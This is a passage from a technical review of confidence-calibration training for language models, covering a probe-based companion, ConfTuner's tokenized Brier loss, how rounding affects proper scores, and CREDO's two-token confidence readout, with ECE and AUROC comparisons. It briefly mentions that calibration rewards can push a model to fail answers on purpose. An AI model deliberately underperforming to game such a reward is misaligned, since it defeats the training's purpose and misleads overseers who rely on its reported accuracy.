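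The companion has the lowest ECE and about the same AUROC as taking ten samples, while adding only 0.2 milliseconds per response. The accuracy comparison again involves different prompts. Asking the GRPO model for its confidence reduced its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which could account for most of DCPO's five-point deficit but a much smaller share of RLCR's.

The companion also did better than an identical network trained only on new responses from the finished model. Ni and colleagues suggest that responses from throughout training are more informative because they include mistakes that the finished model rarely makes. Reusing them also takes less computing time. The companion trained in about 15 seconds, while generating new responses for the other network took 14 hours on one graphics card.

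The advantage was larger on factual questions, although the companion had learned only from mathematics. Its AUROC on them was 0.73, against 0.67 for RLCR and 0.62 for DCPO. A second version of the companion has a target equal to the group's accuracy for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Its ECE on factual questions was 0.104, against 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO. However, its target understates confidence by design. If 70% of the answers to a question are right and the companion can't tell which, the average target in a large group is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That bias may have helped on unfamiliar subjects, where most methods are overconfident.

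CoCal requires access to the model's internal states, and it leaves the model's own stated confidence as inflated as before. An application could display the companion's estimate next to the answer. Getting the model to state that estimate itself would require more training, such as the fine-tuning on a probe's estimates that Xi and colleagues tested.

### Scoring every number at once

When a model samples "90" and earns a reward, the update reflects how well 90% scored, but not whether 85% would have scored better. That information comes only from comparing the rewards for the different numbers the model samples during training.

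Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the sampling by scoring all the numbers together. After the model has written its answer, they read off the probability π(c) that it assigns to each confidence from 0 to 100% and minimize

the sum over all c of π(c) × (c − x)².

The tokenized Brier score averages the Brier loss over the confidence levels the model could state, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 90% a probability of 0.6 and 50% a probability of 0.4, and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Reinforcement learning would instead sample one of the two confidence levels and give the model a reward of either −0.81 or −0.25.

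The tokenized score is the average of those rewards with the sign reversed, so for a given answer it produces the same average update as a Brier reward on the confidence token. It removes sampling noise, but a narrow confidence prior is still a problem because the gradient for each number is still proportional to its probability. In the earlier example, 30% would still get a push of only about 0.0036. ConfTuner applies this push after every answer, while reinforcement learning applies it only when the model states 30%.

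Like Rewarding Doubt, ConfTuner trains only the confidence, so it doesn't need a correctness reward to prevent deliberate failure. Li and colleagues compared it with SaySelf and LACIE, which they retrained on the same models using HotpotQA:

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, untrained | SaySelf | LACIE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.336 | 0.295 | 0.041 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.554 | 0.563 | 0.103 |
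| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.421 |

ConfTuner had the lowest ECE on all three models, but Qwen remained very overconfident, so an exact gradient is evidently not enough on its own to calibrate a model. Li and colleagues' results don't show why Qwen stayed overconfident, though a narrow confidence prior is one possible cause.

### What rounding does to a proper score

Li and colleagues prove that their loss is lowest when the model gives all its probability to the allowed number nearest to p. The loss averages the expected error of each number, weighted by the probability the model gives that number, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the number with the smallest expected error. Under the Brier score, that is the number nearest to p.

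Tan and colleagues showed that other proper scores also favour one of the two allowed numbers on either side of p. The favoured number isn't always the nearer one. On a scale with only 10%, 50% and 90%, the Brier score favours 90% once p is above 0.70. The threshold is higher for the logarithmic score (0.73) and the Brier-log hybrid (0.75) because both penalize overstatement more heavily in this range. With finer steps, the thresholds are almost the same. Between 80% and 90%, the threshold is 0.850 for the Brier score and about 0.855 for the other two.

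A rounded score is therefore no longer strictly proper for p. On an eleven-point scale, the best report is 90% for every p between 0.85 and 0.95. A model that always gives the best report on this scale can still have an ECE of up to 0.05, though rounding raises its expected Brier score by at most 0.0025.

The model can't increase its expected reward by alternating between neighbouring numbers. With p = 0.83, it could state 80% seven times out of ten and 90% otherwise, for an average of 83%. Compared with always stating 83%, that would lower the expected Brier reward by 0.0021, while always stating 80% would lower it by only 0.0009. Fan and colleagues prove that, under squared error, the expected penalty for a sampled confidence equals the penalty for stating its average, plus its variance. The reward therefore favours a single number for each situation.

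Wang and colleagues tested different confidence scales by training Qwen3-8B with CalibSFT and RLCR. ECE on mathematics was 0.141 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, 0.121 with steps of 5% and 0.086 with steps of 1%. Rounding to steps of 5% changes a stated confidence by at most 0.025, so it probably doesn't explain all of the 0.035 difference between the last two. The runs may have differed by chance, or the model may have learned the finer scale better.

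Models state far fewer distinct confidence values than their scale allows. Fan and colleagues found that a user could choose between 15 confidence thresholds with RLCR and 22 with DCPO on their mathematics tests. On programming tasks, the model trained with DCPO gave half of its answers the same top confidence.

### Reading confidence from two tokens

CREDO, a method from Fan and colleagues, replaces the written confidence number with a continuous one. The model writes an answer and an analysis of its confidence, then assigns probabilities to two reserved tokens, H and L. The confidence c is the probability of H divided by the combined probability of H and L. Because c is calculated from these probabilities rather than sampled, it can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can compute its exact gradient with respect to the model's parameters.

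CREDO trains the confidence c with the squared error (c − t)², where t is a target. The gradient is 2(c − t) × c(1 − c), multiplied by the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' raw scores. With c = 0.9 and t = 0.3, 2(c − t) × c(1 − c) is 0.108. Every response pushes c toward t, even if the model has never given a low confidence before.

The factor c(1 − c) slows learning when the model is nearly certain. At c = 0.99, the same target gives a gradient of only 0.014. A logarithmic loss would cancel this factor and leave a gradient of c − t, or 0.69. It would train only the readout and couldn't favour one answer over another, so the usual reason for preferring a Brier term doesn't apply here.

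CREDO's target, like DCPO's, mixes the verdict with the group's accuracy, which reduces noise but biases the result. Fan and colleagues work out the size of the bias. With eight responses and an equal mixture, the best readout is 56% of the answer's success probability plus 44% of the question's average. For the model in the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time when it checks its calculation and 40% when it doesn't, the best readouts would be 79% and 51%. Using only the verdict would remove the bias, and it gave a lower ECE on programming tasks, but the equal mixture had better accuracy and Brier scores in both subjects.

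CREDO also uses confidence to train the answers, giving extra weight to responses whose verdict differs most from the readout, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes. Removing this weighting reduced accuracy in both subjects, so the readout doesn't account for all of CREDO's improvement.

For Qwen3-8B, Fan and colleagues measured the error rate among accepted answers when a user accepts the most confident ones first, averaged over all possible shares accepted:

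| Method | Average error, mathematics | Thresholds, mathematics | Average error, programming | Thresholds, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 7.9% | 21 | 21.5% | 17 |
| RLCR | 5.9% | 15 | 21.4% | 12 |
| DCPO | 5.0% | 22 | 21.3% | 10 |
| CREDO | 2.6% | 372 | 16.8% | 932 |

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of sampling. They took the trained GRPO, RLCR and DCPO models and, without further training, replaced each sampled confidence with an average over the digits the model might have written. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85 for RLCR and from 0.85 to 0.86 for DCPO. ECE hardly changed for RLCR but fell from 0.217 to 0.188 for DCPO.

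Plain GRPO gained the most, with its AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.86. That model was never rewarded for its confidence, yet its digit probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as those of the two models trained to do so. Its ECE was still 0.19 because the averages were much too high.
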